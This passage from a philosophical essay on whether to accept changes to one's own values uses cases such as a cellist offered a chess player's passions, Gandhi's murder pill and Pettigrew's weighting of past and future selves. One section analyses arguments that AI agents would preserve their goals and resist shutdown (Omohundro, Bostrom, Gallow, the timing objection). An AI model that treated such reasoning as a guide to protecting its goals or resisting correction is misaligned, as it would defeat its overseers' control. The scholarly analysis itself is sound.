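Even a 0.16 chance that the change is bad may be too high. If a bad change means a loss of 100 and a harmless one a gain of 10, as before, accepting is worth about −8. If she would approve of 90 per cent of good changes, learning that she would approve of this one justifies accepting it only if she would approve of no more than about 21 per cent of bad ones.

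### When later approval does count

The example of the paper now looks different from the cellist's, regardless of how confident either prediction is. Harman will be glad she worked because working will make things better, which is also why she should work. Her gladness is therefore a sign of the obligation but not its source. If the paper were worthless, she would probably not be glad she spent the evening on it, whereas the chess player would be glad even if the change had been a disaster.

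A person who wants to rely on later approval can ask what would lead them not to approve. Someone who takes up running to feel less tired will be able to tell in six months whether it has worked, and if it hasn't, they probably won't be glad they started. They will judge the result by a wish they already have, which running will not have removed. Later approval can carry considerable weight, even when the experience has changed what someone values, if they reach it gradually, have chances to become disappointed, and keep the concerns they started with.

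Sometimes later approval is itself a reason to act, not just evidence of one. In Howard's example, someone deciding whether to sing at a karaoke night would be glad if they did and sorry if they didn't, and that is reason enough to sing. Little else is at stake, and much of the point of singing is to have done it. Some theories of well-being go further and hold that a life goes well when the person's desires are satisfied, so future satisfaction is itself a reason. Harman mentions this view to distinguish it from hers.

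If the cellist appealed to such a theory to count the chess player's contentment as a benefit, she would have to count the musician's contentment too, since she will be glad of refusing if she refuses. She would then have to compare how well each life satisfied the desires of the person living it. A chess player who is glad of the exchange but loses most of her games, misses her friends in the quartet and cannot earn a living might have many more frustrated desires than the musician she replaced.

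The narrow version of the procedure could give the cellist better evidence because it leaves her standards alone. She might regret the exchange, so the clinic can't guarantee her approval. But if she knew that she would approve, she would know that the change had met standards the clinic had not altered in its own favour.

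## Judging the change by present values

This evening, the cellist can use her current standards to judge the life the clinic would give her and everything she expects the chess player to do. On this view, someone deciding whether to change should ask how well each outcome would serve what they care about now. Their later opinion of the change counts only if they already care what they will think of it, or if that opinion is evidence of something else they care about.

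### Gandhi and the murder pill

Yudkowsky's usual illustration is Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. In Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He expects that if he took it, he would go on to murder people. He regards those deaths as bad, so he refuses.

Gandhi is counting deaths, as some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose he has an 80 per cent chance of killing ten people if he takes the pill, and will kill nobody if he doesn't. In a second case, suppose a kidnapper will murder twenty hostages unless Gandhi takes the pill.

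| Gandhi's choice | Expected deaths | His opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the pill | 0 | Glad he refused |
| Takes the pill | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | Glad he took it |
| Refuses, and the kidnapper kills the hostages | 20 | Sorry he refused |
| Takes the pill to save the hostages | 8 | Glad he took it |

In the first case Gandhi would be glad of either choice afterwards, so he can't use his later opinion to decide. He can use his present values, by which eight deaths are worse than none. He would give the same answer if the pill also made him ecstatic about killing, because the expected number of deaths would not change. The questioner in the 2015 exchange could not say what was wrong with waking up wanting to kill puppies, because nobody would be left to complain. Gandhi's objection holds even if nobody complains afterwards, because it concerns the people he would kill.

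An agent that judges a change by its present values may still choose to change those values, as the hostage case shows. If Gandhi cares only about how many people die, he should take the pill and give up his concern for human life, because fewer people will die if he does. If he also minds being the killer himself, as the real Gandhi surely would have, he may still refuse.

### What Gary's preferences are about

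Yudkowsky uses the example of a man called Gary to explain why Gandhi can ignore how satisfied he would be after the change. When Gary asks what is right, he is asking something like which arrangement would be fair or would help people have more fun, not which would match the preferences in his own brain. A pill that made him like unfairness would not make unfairness fair, so he has no reason to take the pill.

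Yudkowsky takes Gary's refusal as proof of this, but Gary would also refuse if he cared only that the world should match the preferences he has today, because a Gary who liked unfairness would work against those preferences. A critic therefore suggested another test, in which Gary can travel back in time and give himself the pill at the age of two. If he only wanted the world and his preferences to match, he might agree, since he would then have grown up liking unfairness and would find the world much more to his taste. He would refuse if he cared about fairness.

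People care about many things the way Gary cares about fairness, but not about everything. Someone who wants carrots on Friday usually wants them only if they will still like carrots then. A want that is conditional on its own lasting gives no reason to refuse a change that would remove it, because it can't be frustrated once it is gone. This is why the carrot lover could agree to the swap, while Gandhi, whose want was not conditional in this way, could not.

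The cellist therefore has to work out which of her wants are conditional. She wants new strings next month only if she is still playing. She wants her niece to get into the conservatory whether or not she herself still cares about it next spring, so this want counts against the procedure. Her love of playing is harder to classify. She may want to play only for as long as she loves it, in which case losing that love would remove both her wish to play and her reason to. Or she may think that the Bach suites deserve a lifetime's work from anyone able to play them, in which case the chess player would be neglecting something important, even if she were content. She can't settle this by asking how strongly she feels, because conditional wants can also be very strong.

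### Changes that present values favour

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky says that if he were told his ability to care about other people was neurologically damaged, and were offered a pill to repair it, he would take the pill. This is a basic preference change, since he would learn nothing from taking it. He can still favour the change beforehand, provided that the damage has left him with the belief that other people matter or with some wish to treat them well, because he would do better by that standard after the repair.

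A reader of the essay considered the opposite pill, which would turn him into a sociopath. He said that his highest aim was his own happiness and that he helped people because he liked to. He kept thinking he would be miserable as a sociopath, then remembering that by hypothesis he would not be. He eventually decided that the sociopath would be someone else, and that he didn't know whether he cared if that person was happy. Gandhi doesn't have to decide whether he would still be the same person after taking his pill, because his victims would be killed in either case. But someone who values other people only as a source of his own pleasure has no such reason to refuse, and if he counts the sociopath's happiness as his own, his present values might favour the pill.

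Present aims can also favour a change for reasons unrelated to the merits of the new values. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who has two buttons. Her only goal is to press the left button as many times as possible. Pressing it replaces this goal with the sole goal of pressing the right button, and pressing the right button restores her original goal. If she has ten presses and always does what she wants at the time, she will alternate between the buttons and press the left one five times. If she insists on protecting her goal, she can never press the left button, so the change is worth making by her present standard.

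A less artificial case is a shopkeeper whom gangsters threaten every month. He might be safer if he came to hate giving in so much that he would rather see the shop burn, as long as the gangsters knew this. He would be adopting a preference he now thinks excessive, because it would protect what he already cares about.

### One pill at a time

Judging a change by present values becomes harder when the change comes in instalments. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance would still not kill anybody, and the money could save lives. So Gandhi accepts, and the person then repeats the offer.

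Suppose Gandhi decides that he can safely go down to 95 per cent, and so plans to take five pills. After the fifth, the decision about the sixth is made by a man with 95 per cent of Gandhi's pacifism. This man doesn't want to become a murderer either, but he cares a little less about it and thinks 90 per cent would be safe. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable with a fall of five points, then after twenty rounds and a hundred pills he has no reluctance left. Each of these men judged the next five pills by the values he had at the time, and the first would have been horrified by the result.

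The first Gandhi can avoid this if he looks far enough ahead. Suppose that each million dollars saves ten lives, that five pills lead to no killings, and that a hundred pills lead to three thousand. Taking five pills would then save fifty lives. But if nothing will stop him at five, he is choosing between no pills and a hundred, and the hundred would save a thousand people and kill three thousand. He should refuse even the first pill, though that pill alone would earn him a million dollars with almost no drawback.

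Alexander's remedy is precommitment. Gandhi could swear an oath to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit is a "Schelling point", an arbitrary line that takes on special value as a place to stop. The second method is safer because the man at 95 per cent will want to move the line to 90, and if he judges by the values he has then, he has some reason to break an oath. The values Gandhi starts with can therefore justify making a commitment without giving his later self a reason to keep it, but the threat of losing his possessions does give him one.

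A series of changes has not necessarily gone wrong just because the first self would reject where it ends. Most people's moral education is also a series of small steps, and a devout child might be appalled by the tolerant adult he will become. Alexander's example persuades because readers share the first Gandhi's opinion of murder. Someone who thinks the child was wrong about tolerance needs more than the first self's objection to show that a series of changes has gone wrong.

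### Goal preservation in artificial agents

Gandhi would refuse the pill because it would make him stop protecting people, and an artificial agent with quite different goals might protect those goals for a similar reason. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification, but allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change theirs. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so the word doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

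The philosopher Nick Bostrom included goal preservation in his instrumental convergence thesis. The first half of the thesis, which *Instrumental succession* quotes, is that attaining certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The second half is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. The standard example is a machine that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. It would not make itself indifferent to paperclips, because fewer paperclips would then exist. Arbital adds that a system might want to improve itself without altering its goals but lack the skill to do so.

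Some versions of the argument are too strong. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* reports a version in which an agent that aims only to maximise its utility function will *never* choose an action that it expects to alter that function. Sia's buttons are a counterexample. Bostrom claims only that preservation is likely, but even this claim needs more than the first half of his thesis. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because of the time it would take.

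*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a related gap in the argument that artificial agents will resist being switched off. Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals overall, so predicting whether it will resist requires knowing what its goals are and how much weight each has. The same is true of preserving goals. An agent that wants to make paperclips and also wants to obey its makers has a reason to resist when they try to change its goals and a reason to let them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty. Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin finds that the existing accounts do not support the argument.

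### The timing objection

These criticisms do not challenge the central step, which is the claim that it is irrational for an agent to drop a goal if doing so would prevent the goal's achievement. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that this is not irrational.

Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality. Ends-rationality is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Bostrom needs his conclusion to follow from means-rationality alone, because he also holds that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. He therefore can't assume that a superintelligence would keep a goal because the goal was worth having.

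In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall.

1. An agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
2. On the first day Marian has the goal, and she does the painting that the first day requires.
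3. On the second day she does no painting, but she no longer has the goal.
4. So at no time does she fail to take a required means to a goal she has.

Southan and colleagues deny only that means-rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They agree that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and they don't predict that artificial agents will drop their goals. They also accept that an agent might have other reasons to keep its goals, such as a belief that dropping them would be wrong.

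The obvious reply is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she can see that there won't be one unless she keeps wanting it. Keeping the goal is therefore necessary for achieving it, and she fails to do so while she still has the goal.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its end. If Marian threw away all the blue paint, she would wake up wanting a blue wall and unable to have one. But they treat dropping the goal itself as a special case, because the agent will no longer have the goal by the time it fails to achieve it.

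The critic who tells Marian's story answers that means-irrationality lies in neglecting the means, not in the later failure. An example supports him. A woman wants her daughter to inherit the house and knows that this will happen only if she signs a will, but she never gets round to it. She was plainly irrational not to sign, even though she is dead and has no goals by the time the house goes to someone else. Southan and colleagues can agree that she was irrational and still keep their special case, because the will is not itself a goal. But they justified the special case on the grounds that the agent no longer has the goal when the failure occurs, which is equally true of the dead woman, so they need a different justification.

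Several readers suspected that the argument applies only to short-sighted agents that consider nothing beyond their next step. The real disagreement is about which values an agent should use when it looks ahead. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the state of the world on successive days, let *V*₀ be the agent's values now, and let *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on be its values on those days. An agent might maximise

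*V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + *V*₀(*s*₃) + …

or it might maximise

*V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + *V*₃(*s*₃) + …

An agent that judges every future day by its present values, as Gandhi does, will generally protect them. Another kind of agent judges each day by the values it will have on that day. If it could, it would give itself goals that are very easy to achieve, and it would welcome a pill that made it want only what was going to happen anyway. Southan holds that a means-rational agent need not be of either kind. It can look as far ahead as it likes and regard the failure of a goal as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has the goal. On this account, giving up a goal neither satisfies it nor leaves it unsatisfied.

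That description fits conditional wants exactly. In another example from the debate, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops this goal on Monday night and declines a friend's offer of cake on Tuesday. Hardly anyone would call her irrational, because most people want cake only for as long as they like it. It is much harder to believe that Gandhi's goal is conditional in this way, because he wants people to stay alive on Tuesday whatever he will want then. Ronya does want cake on Monday, so one critic went too far in complaining that a goal is scarcely a goal if the agent can regard its failure so calmly. But the objection does work best for conditional wants, and the definition of means-rationality cannot settle whether a superintelligence would have goals of that kind.

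The dispute affects how strongly the cellist can be criticized on the basis of her present values. If the timing objection succeeds, giving up music would not make her inconsistent or muddled, even if she loves it unconditionally this evening. She could still refuse for her niece's sake, with the same reasons as before, but instrumental rationality would not require her to refuse.

### What random desires would favour

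Gallow examines goal preservation without assuming that the agent, Sia, wants anything in particular. He supposes that her desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she is more likely than not to keep them.

He samples Sia's desires under three conditions. First, we expect each possible world to satisfy her desires equally well on average. Second, our probabilities are symmetric around that average, so a world is as likely to exceed it by a given amount as to fall short by that amount. Third, learning how much she likes some worlds doesn't change our probabilities for how much she likes the others.

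Sia then chooses whether to keep or change her desires, and afterwards chooses between *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires, she will certainly choose *a*. If she keeps them, she will choose whichever she now prefers. Suppose first that she cares only about getting *a* or *b*, not about what her desires are. Then she never has a reason to change them. Half the time she prefers *b*, so she keeps her desires in order to get it. The other half she prefers *a*, which she will get either way, so she is indifferent.

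Now suppose that she may also care about the change itself. Three results are possible: she keeps her desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. Changing is best only if she prefers the third result to both of the others. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If we also assume that the probabilities for each world have the same shape, each result is equally likely to be her favourite. She keeps her desires in two of the three, so the probability that she keeps them is 2/3.

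In this example, the bias arises because Sia, by keeping her desires, leaves the second choice to someone who agrees with her, and so gets the better of two results instead of one fixed result. If she could choose among nine options at the second stage, and the changed Sia would still certainly take one particular option, the probability of keeping her desires would rise to 9/10.

This supports Bostrom on goal preservation, but only modestly. The result concerns one simple decision, whereas Gallow's more general theorems apply to every decision of a certain kind. He thinks the same mechanism should operate in many other decisions, but says he has no natural way to assign probabilities to the ones a real agent would face. He also accepts only for the sake of argument that desires are sampled at random. Engineers who train a system for a task may be more likely to produce a desire to do that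 task than any other desire.

The result also does not answer the timing objection, because Gallow assumes that Sia ranks later outcomes by her present desires. Southan and colleagues deny that means-rationality requires this. If they are right, Gallow's figure for how often an agent would preserve its desires applies to an agent that cares about the future as Gandhi does, but not to one that cares about it as Ronya does.

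### The last meta-preference

The 2015 questioner looked for an objection that the pill could not remove, but found that a stronger pill could always change the meta-preference at the next level. If every refusal appeals to a preference one level up, it is unclear what justifies the highest one.

An appeal to higher and higher preferences is needed only if an objection must survive the pill in order to count, and Gandhi's objection doesn't have to. He refuses because he wants nobody to be murdered, and this preference needs no support from a higher one. He wants to go on caring about murder because he cares about it now and predicts what he would do if he stopped. Higher preferences may give some people additional reasons, as when the cellist objects to getting her passions from clinics, but Gandhi could refuse without ever having thought about his own preferences. Nor does a conviction lack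 support just because a pill could remove it. A pill might convince the cellist that seven and five make thirteen, and she can decline it without first forming a higher belief about which beliefs about arithmetic to keep.

But one can still ask what justifies the first preference. Gandhi might say that murder takes from people the lives they want to lead, then explain why that matters, and so on. Unless he can give new reasons forever, he will eventually reach a claim he has no reason for or repeat himself. Yudkowsky is content with reasons that circle back to where they began. If someone asks what justifies Gary's standard, Gary can apply the standard to itself and answer that it does seem better to care about fairness than about one's own desires. Yudkowsky thinks that asking for a justification from outside every standard is a malformed question, because it presupposes a property of rightness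 that one could detach from happiness and attach to pain.

A justification without a final step can still rule out some standards. Suppose a man despises people for copying their fathers' opinions, then finds out that he does so because his father did. By his own standard, he should despise himself for holding it. Gary's standard doesn't have this problem. But the Gandhi who has taken the pill can also apply his new standard to itself, and it will seem better to him to care about killing than about other people's lives. Gary and Gandhi both pass this test, so passing it cannot be what makes one of them right.

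Tracing their reasons back to an axiom would not settle whether Gandhi or the killer is right, because the killer's reasons could end in a different axiom from Gandhi's. A moral realist will say that facts about murder support Gandhi, and that his present values deserve authority only because they reflect those facts. An anti-realist has to say that Gandhi is right by the standard he and most of us use, and that there is no further standard by which to judge him.

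However, the regress doesn't support the case for Gandhi taking the pill. That case also needs a premise, such as the questioner's, that the future self should decide because it will live in the future world. One can ask what justifies that premise too, and a pill could remove it as easily as it could remove Gandhi's pacifism. If the lack of a final justification made refusing unreasonable, it would also make accepting unreasonable.

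A simpler defense of using present values is that a person has no others to decide with. This is true, but it doesn't settle how much weight she should give to what she will want later. The cellist must decide this evening with her present values, and they may include a wish to respect what the chess player will want. Gandhi's values give the killer's wishes no weight against the victims' lives, but that reason for disregarding a later self's wishes doesn't apply when they harm no one.

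### Bad values

Suppose someone offers a contented torturer a pill that will make him kind. He refuses because he expects that, once kind, he would let the prisoners go, and he regards this as a loss. His reasoning has the same form as Gandhi's. If Gandhi may judge the change by his present values, it seems the torturer may too, and the worst people would then have as good a reason as the best to stay as they are.

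Yudkowsky would reply that people can be wrong about what their own values imply. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* describes Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong. Bob may be mistaken about what a fetus can sense, or his idea of a person may rest on confusions about consciousness. He may also have rejected his religious upbringing but still be influenced by it when he weighs considerations. Correcting any of these errors would change his verdict by standards he already accepts. The torturer may likewise believe that his prisoners deserve torture, or that they feel less than he does, and he might want the pill if he learned otherwise. This reply relies less on the values a person has now and more on idealized values.

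The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that argument can't change some people's minds. Bob may keep insisting that abortion is wrong even though this conflicts with other things he says, and perhaps only brain surgery would change his mind. Chappell wants to be able to say that Bob is still mistaken, and doubts that Yudkowsky can say so. This worry applies to the clinic because it offers something like brain surgery. If Bob judges the operation by his present values, he will refuse it for the same bad reasons that the operation would correct.

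Some philosophers think that reason can criticise even what a person wants for its own sake. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith gives up the explanation of this he gave in a book thirty years earlier, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. If Smith can find one, the torturer's refusal may be unreasonable even if he has all his facts right. Otherwise, a defender of present values has to admit that the torturer reasons correctly from terrible premises. That is uncomfortable, but other people don't have to put up with him, because his victims and the police have present values too, and by those values they should stop him.

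The same stubbornness protects people whose values are good. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that, if fully informed, the man would choose to take a pill to change his orientation. Many doctors once regarded homosexuality as a defect and would have called such a pill a repair. But a gay man who judged the pill by what he cared about, perhaps including the man he loved, had good reason to refuse it. Describing a change as restoring a lost capacity is therefore not enough to justify it. Yudkowsky's own pill was acceptable because he already wanted what it would restore.

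How much entrenchment matters depends on how good a person's values are compared with the values that would replace them, and nobody can make that comparison without using some values. But a person can suspect that they are wrong about something without knowing what it is. At nine the cellist was sure about the horses, and at forty she may well be sure of something equally doubtful. If she cares about living well, and not only about living the way she now thinks is good, her present values give her a reason to stay open to argument and experience. They give her much less reason to accept the clinic's offer, because the procedure would replace her love of music just as smoothly whether or not she was wrong about it.

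## Giving weight to both earlier and later preferences

If the cellist judges only by her present values and doesn't care what the chess player will want, the chess player's preferences get no weight. Some philosophers think that a person's later preferences should get weight whether or not the person cares about them now, and that earlier preferences should too.

### The nobleman's promise

Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who is due to inherit vast estates. Pettigrew (2018) retells the story in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, where the nobleman is Pyotr, a socialist who wants to give the land to the peasants who farm it. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals and expects to lose his. So he signs a document that will transfer the land when his father dies. Only his wife, Anna, can void it, and she promises to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years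 later his father dies, and Pyotr, now thoroughly bourgeois, asks Anna to void the document.

Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, which is puzzling because someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. His explanation is that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, not the man she made the promise to, so he can't release her from it, just as a son can't release his father from a promise made to the son's mother.

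If Parfit is right, being the same human being does not by itself give a later self control over everything an earlier self arranged. But Anna's duty has a simpler explanation. Pyotr asked for a promise that would survive his own change of mind, as Odysseus did with his crew, and she could owe it to him to keep it even if he were the same man in every sense. Our sympathy for the peasants also affects our verdict. Suppose a young landlord fears that he will grow generous and makes his wife promise to keep the land in the family. If he begs her at fifty to let the peasants have it, few of us would want her to hold him to his earlier wish, so the earlier self does not always take priority either.

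Unlike Pyotr's case, Pettigrew's example of Fernando involves no promise. Fernando can bind himself now to giving 10 per cent of his pension payments to effective charities after he retires, though he knows that by then he will want the money for his children. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. Fernando's and Pyotr's preferences will change whatever they do, and they control only where the money or the land goes. The cellist's case is harder because she can decide whether her preferences change at all.

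### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He knew he would dislike having less time for his friends, but he had watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more. He proposes that we treat a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group, with the present self deciding on the group's behalf. The members all want accurate beliefs, so none can complain if the present self relies on its own best estimate of the facts, but their values differ, so they could complain if it consulted only its own.

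The present self therefore uses its own probabilities and a weighted average of everyone's utilities. The value of an option *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × [α₁U₁(*s*) + α₂U₂(*s*) + … + αₙUₙ(*s*)]

Here *s* is a way things might go, including how the person's values develop, and P(*s* | *a*) is its probability if the person chooses *a*. U₁, U₂ and so on are the utilities that the successive selves assign to *s*. The weights α₁, α₂ and so on lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The person should choose the option with the highest value.

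Suppose the cellist is certain how each choice would turn out, and that only two selves count, tonight's and a later one. Tonight she gives 8 to a life in music and 2 to a life in chess. If she refuses, her later self will also give music 8. If she accepts, the chess player will give chess 10. With a weight *w* on tonight's self, the two options score

refusing: 8*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8

accepting: 2*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 8*w*

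Refusing the change is better only if *w*, the weight on the cellist's preferences, is greater than 1/4. The cellist's horror this evening counts for a good deal, but the chess player's contentment outweighs it if her preferences get more than three quarters of the weight.

Treating all selves equally does not settle the argument about weights, because we still have to decide how many selves there are. Suppose the cellist is forty, has played since she was six, expects to live another forty years, and counts each year as one self. Suppose too that her past selves would have given the two lives the same scores she gives them tonight.

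| Selves that count equally | Total weight on past and present selves | Refusing | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight's self and one later self | 0.50 | 8 | 6.0 |
| This year and forty later years | 0.02 | 8 | 9.8 |
| Thirty-four past years, this year and forty later years | 0.47 | 8 | 6.3 |

Her decision now depends on whether the past counts, which is one of the most disputed questions about the weights.

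### Setting the weights

Pettigrew finds few strict rules of rationality here and mostly offers considerations for a person to reflect on. He takes from Parfit the idea that we should care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. Two selves can be connected by shared memories, beliefs or values, or by sacrifices one made that benefit the other.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. The cellist's longing for horses at nine seems to support him. Pettigrew's counterexample is Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician. She practised when she would have liked to see her friends, and studied hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago her values flipped, and now she wants to study particle physics at a university that would not have admitted her without that work. Pettigrew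 thinks she may reasonably give some weight to the selves who did the work. He compares her to a young woman who goes to university partly because her late grandmother, who gave up a great deal for her education, wanted her to. According to Cardiff University's plainer account of the view, a person may even have an obligation to such past selves.

This explains why the preferences about horses and the cello might count differently. The nine-year-old presumably gave up very little for the horses, whereas the cellist's earlier selves spent thirty-four years practising scales, and the chess player would live on what those earlier selves earned.

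A late wish may also fail to express a new value. Parfit and James Griffin suggested the case of a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed as evidence that past values count. Pettigrew thinks this is more plausibly a case of temptation, in which terror stops the man from acting on values he still has. He contrasts this man with a woman who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and calls for a priest after a car accident on her way home. Because her values have really changed, he thinks it is permissible for her to have a priest.

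Equal weights have another drawback, which Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. Suppose an activist can either make an oppressive society slightly better or teach herself to like it as it is. Her past, present and future selves would all rate the improved society 4. Her past and present selves rate the existing one 2, but her future self will rate it 9 if she learns to like it. The average for activism is 4 and the average for learning to like the existing society is (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, so under equal weights she should do the latter. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. Even when less is at stake, we say that people who trade in their values for ones that are easier to satisfy have "sold out". Research he cites indicates that police training itself makes recruits' values fit the job better, so this kind of change is a realistic possibility.

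He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values, on the matters relevant to the decision, are close to one's present ones. The chess player would then get much less weight, and the cellist could easily refuse. But this rule also protects bad values. If the contented torturer considers a pill that would make him kind, his later self will get little weight because that self is kind. The rule moves the average back towards present values, so it has some of the same problems as relying on present values alone.

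Averaging earlier and later preferences at least prevents approval produced by the change from settling the matter, because the selves who existed before the change also count. Pettigrew later used this feature to look for a better test of whether a nudge is legitimate, since people may judge it legitimate afterwards only because it changed their values.

### Comparing one self's 8 with another's 10

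The cellist's calculation assumed that the musician's 8 and the chess player's 10 are on the same scale, but the usual way of measuring utility doesn't guarantee this. It assigns two arbitrary numbers, say 0 and 10, to a person's worst and best outcomes, and derives the other numbers from that person's choices between gambles. If the cellist finds life in the quartet exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, that life gets an 8. The chess player's numbers would come from her own choices in the same way. Averaging the two sets could be like averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit.

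We could stipulate that every self gives 0 to its worst outcome and 1 to its best. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse ways for life to go. Each new worst outcome gets a score of 0, which raises the scores of outcomes above it, including eating a lemon ice cream, though Michael doesn't value the ice cream any more than before.

We could instead look for something that both selves value equally, but this is difficult even with chocolate, which the cellist may well still enjoy after the procedure. Utilities apply primarily to complete outcomes, and the chess player values "eating chocolate as a chess player" more than the musician does. Pettigrew instead compares differences in utility. The cellist might judge that the difference between how much the chess player would value a life in chess and how much she values it now equals the difference between how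 much she now values playing in her quartet and playing in an amateur orchestra. Two suitable judgments of this kind are enough to put both selves' utilities on one scale.

Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect such judgments of people. But they require the cellist to estimate the feelings of someone she has never been, which the philosopher L. A. Paul thinks people cannot do for some life-changing experiences. The thirty-four musical years may also be hard to score, because people often misremember how much they valued something, as Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change*.

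### When the choice decides who will exist

Suppose the cellist gets the size of these differences right but misplaces the chess player's zero point, so that all the chess player's scores are 3 units too high. She corrects this by subtracting 3 from each. If the same people existed whichever option she chose, the correction wouldn't affect her decision, because it would lower every option's score by the same amount. But the chess player exists only if the cellist accepts, so the correction lowers only the score for accepting. Accepting now scores 2*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 5*w*, while refusing still scores 8, so refusing scores higher whatever the weights.

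Pettigrew concludes that the selves' utility scales must share a zero as well as a unit. The cellist has to know how much the chess player would value her own life, not only how much she would prefer it to a life in music.

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers a choice in which this difference is decisive. You know that if you marry you will prefer being single, and that if you stay single you will prefer being married. You will regret either choice, so Howard's method of comparing regrets gives no guidance. Bykvist holds that only how you feel about a life while you are leading it matters for prudence. Suppose that if married you would rate marriage 5 and single life 7, and if single you would rate marriage 6 and single life 4. On his view, you should compare the 5 with the 4 and marry, even though you will regret it.

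If we apply this rule to the years after the cellist's appointment, we compare the chess player's 10 with the later musician's 8 and leave out tonight's 2. Accepting then seems prudent. But the rule covers only what is good for the cellist, not what she owes her niece.

It also means that someone can prefer the life that is worse for her. If the cellist refuses, she will wholeheartedly prefer music, but the life in chess that she turned down would have scored higher. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, warns that we risk incoherence if we use a person's preferences to determine what is better for them and their desires to determine what is good for them. These two standards conflict once the cellist has refused, because she prefers music but chess is better by the strength of desire within each life. Anyone who wants to base well-being on attitudes has to say which standard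 takes priority.

Attitudes to the past raise a similar question. *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (Bykvist 2022) describes someone who in youth favoured an adventurous life over the quiet old age ahead, but in old age favours the quiet life. Which period was better for this person? If later attitudes count, the adventurous years can become worse long after they end. The chess player might look back on thirty-four years of music as a waste, and the cellist would then have to count that loss against accepting.

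### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson devised a harder test for any view that counts a new self's satisfaction. He imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will immediately replace these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The new desires are easier to satisfy, and he is assured that his life as a whole will contain more satisfaction if he takes the pill. We can suppose that Sam and the others get a similar pill, so nobody misses him. Would it be better for him to take it?

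Suppose again that refusing scores 8 and that the present self gives the changed life 2. Let *X* be the changed self's score for its own life and *v* the weight on that self. Accepting scores

2(1 − *v*) + *vX* = 2 + *v*(*X* − 2)

and wins if *v*(*X* − 2) is greater than 6. With *v* at one half, the pill has to bring *X* above 14. With *v* at one tenth, it has to bring *X* above 62. A fixed weight, however small, only sets a price, and a sufficiently powerful pill can meet it.

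Pettigrew can reply that the weight should not be fixed. He notes that as Fernando's later self becomes more extreme, its values move further from Fernando's present ones, so its weight falls. This protects Arneson's attachments only if the weight falls fast enough. If *v* is 5/*X*, then *v*(*X* − 2) never reaches 5 and Fernando should always refuse the pill. If *v* is 1/√*X*, the weight falls more slowly, and he should take a pill that brings *X* to 100, since *v*(*X* − 2) is then 9.8. Both formulas give closer selves more weight, so that principle alone doesn't determine which to use.

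A more radical response gives no positive weight to satisfactions the pill would create. On "preference-affecting" views, it is good to satisfy preferences but not to create new ones in order to satisfy them, much as some philosophers favour making people happy but are neutral about creating more people who would be happy. If Arneson refuses the pill, he never comes to love sermons, so his refusal neglects nobody's wishes. By contrast, a young man who saves nothing for his old age ignores preferences he is going to have.

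This view fits the reluctance many people feel about the pill, but it seems to count too many preference changes as bad. Children acquire new interests, and most adults are glad that they didn't marry the first person they fell in love with. Defenders answer that such changes usually serve something the person wants or will want anyway, such as company or relief from boredom. A new interest may also bring out an existing disposition to enjoy something.

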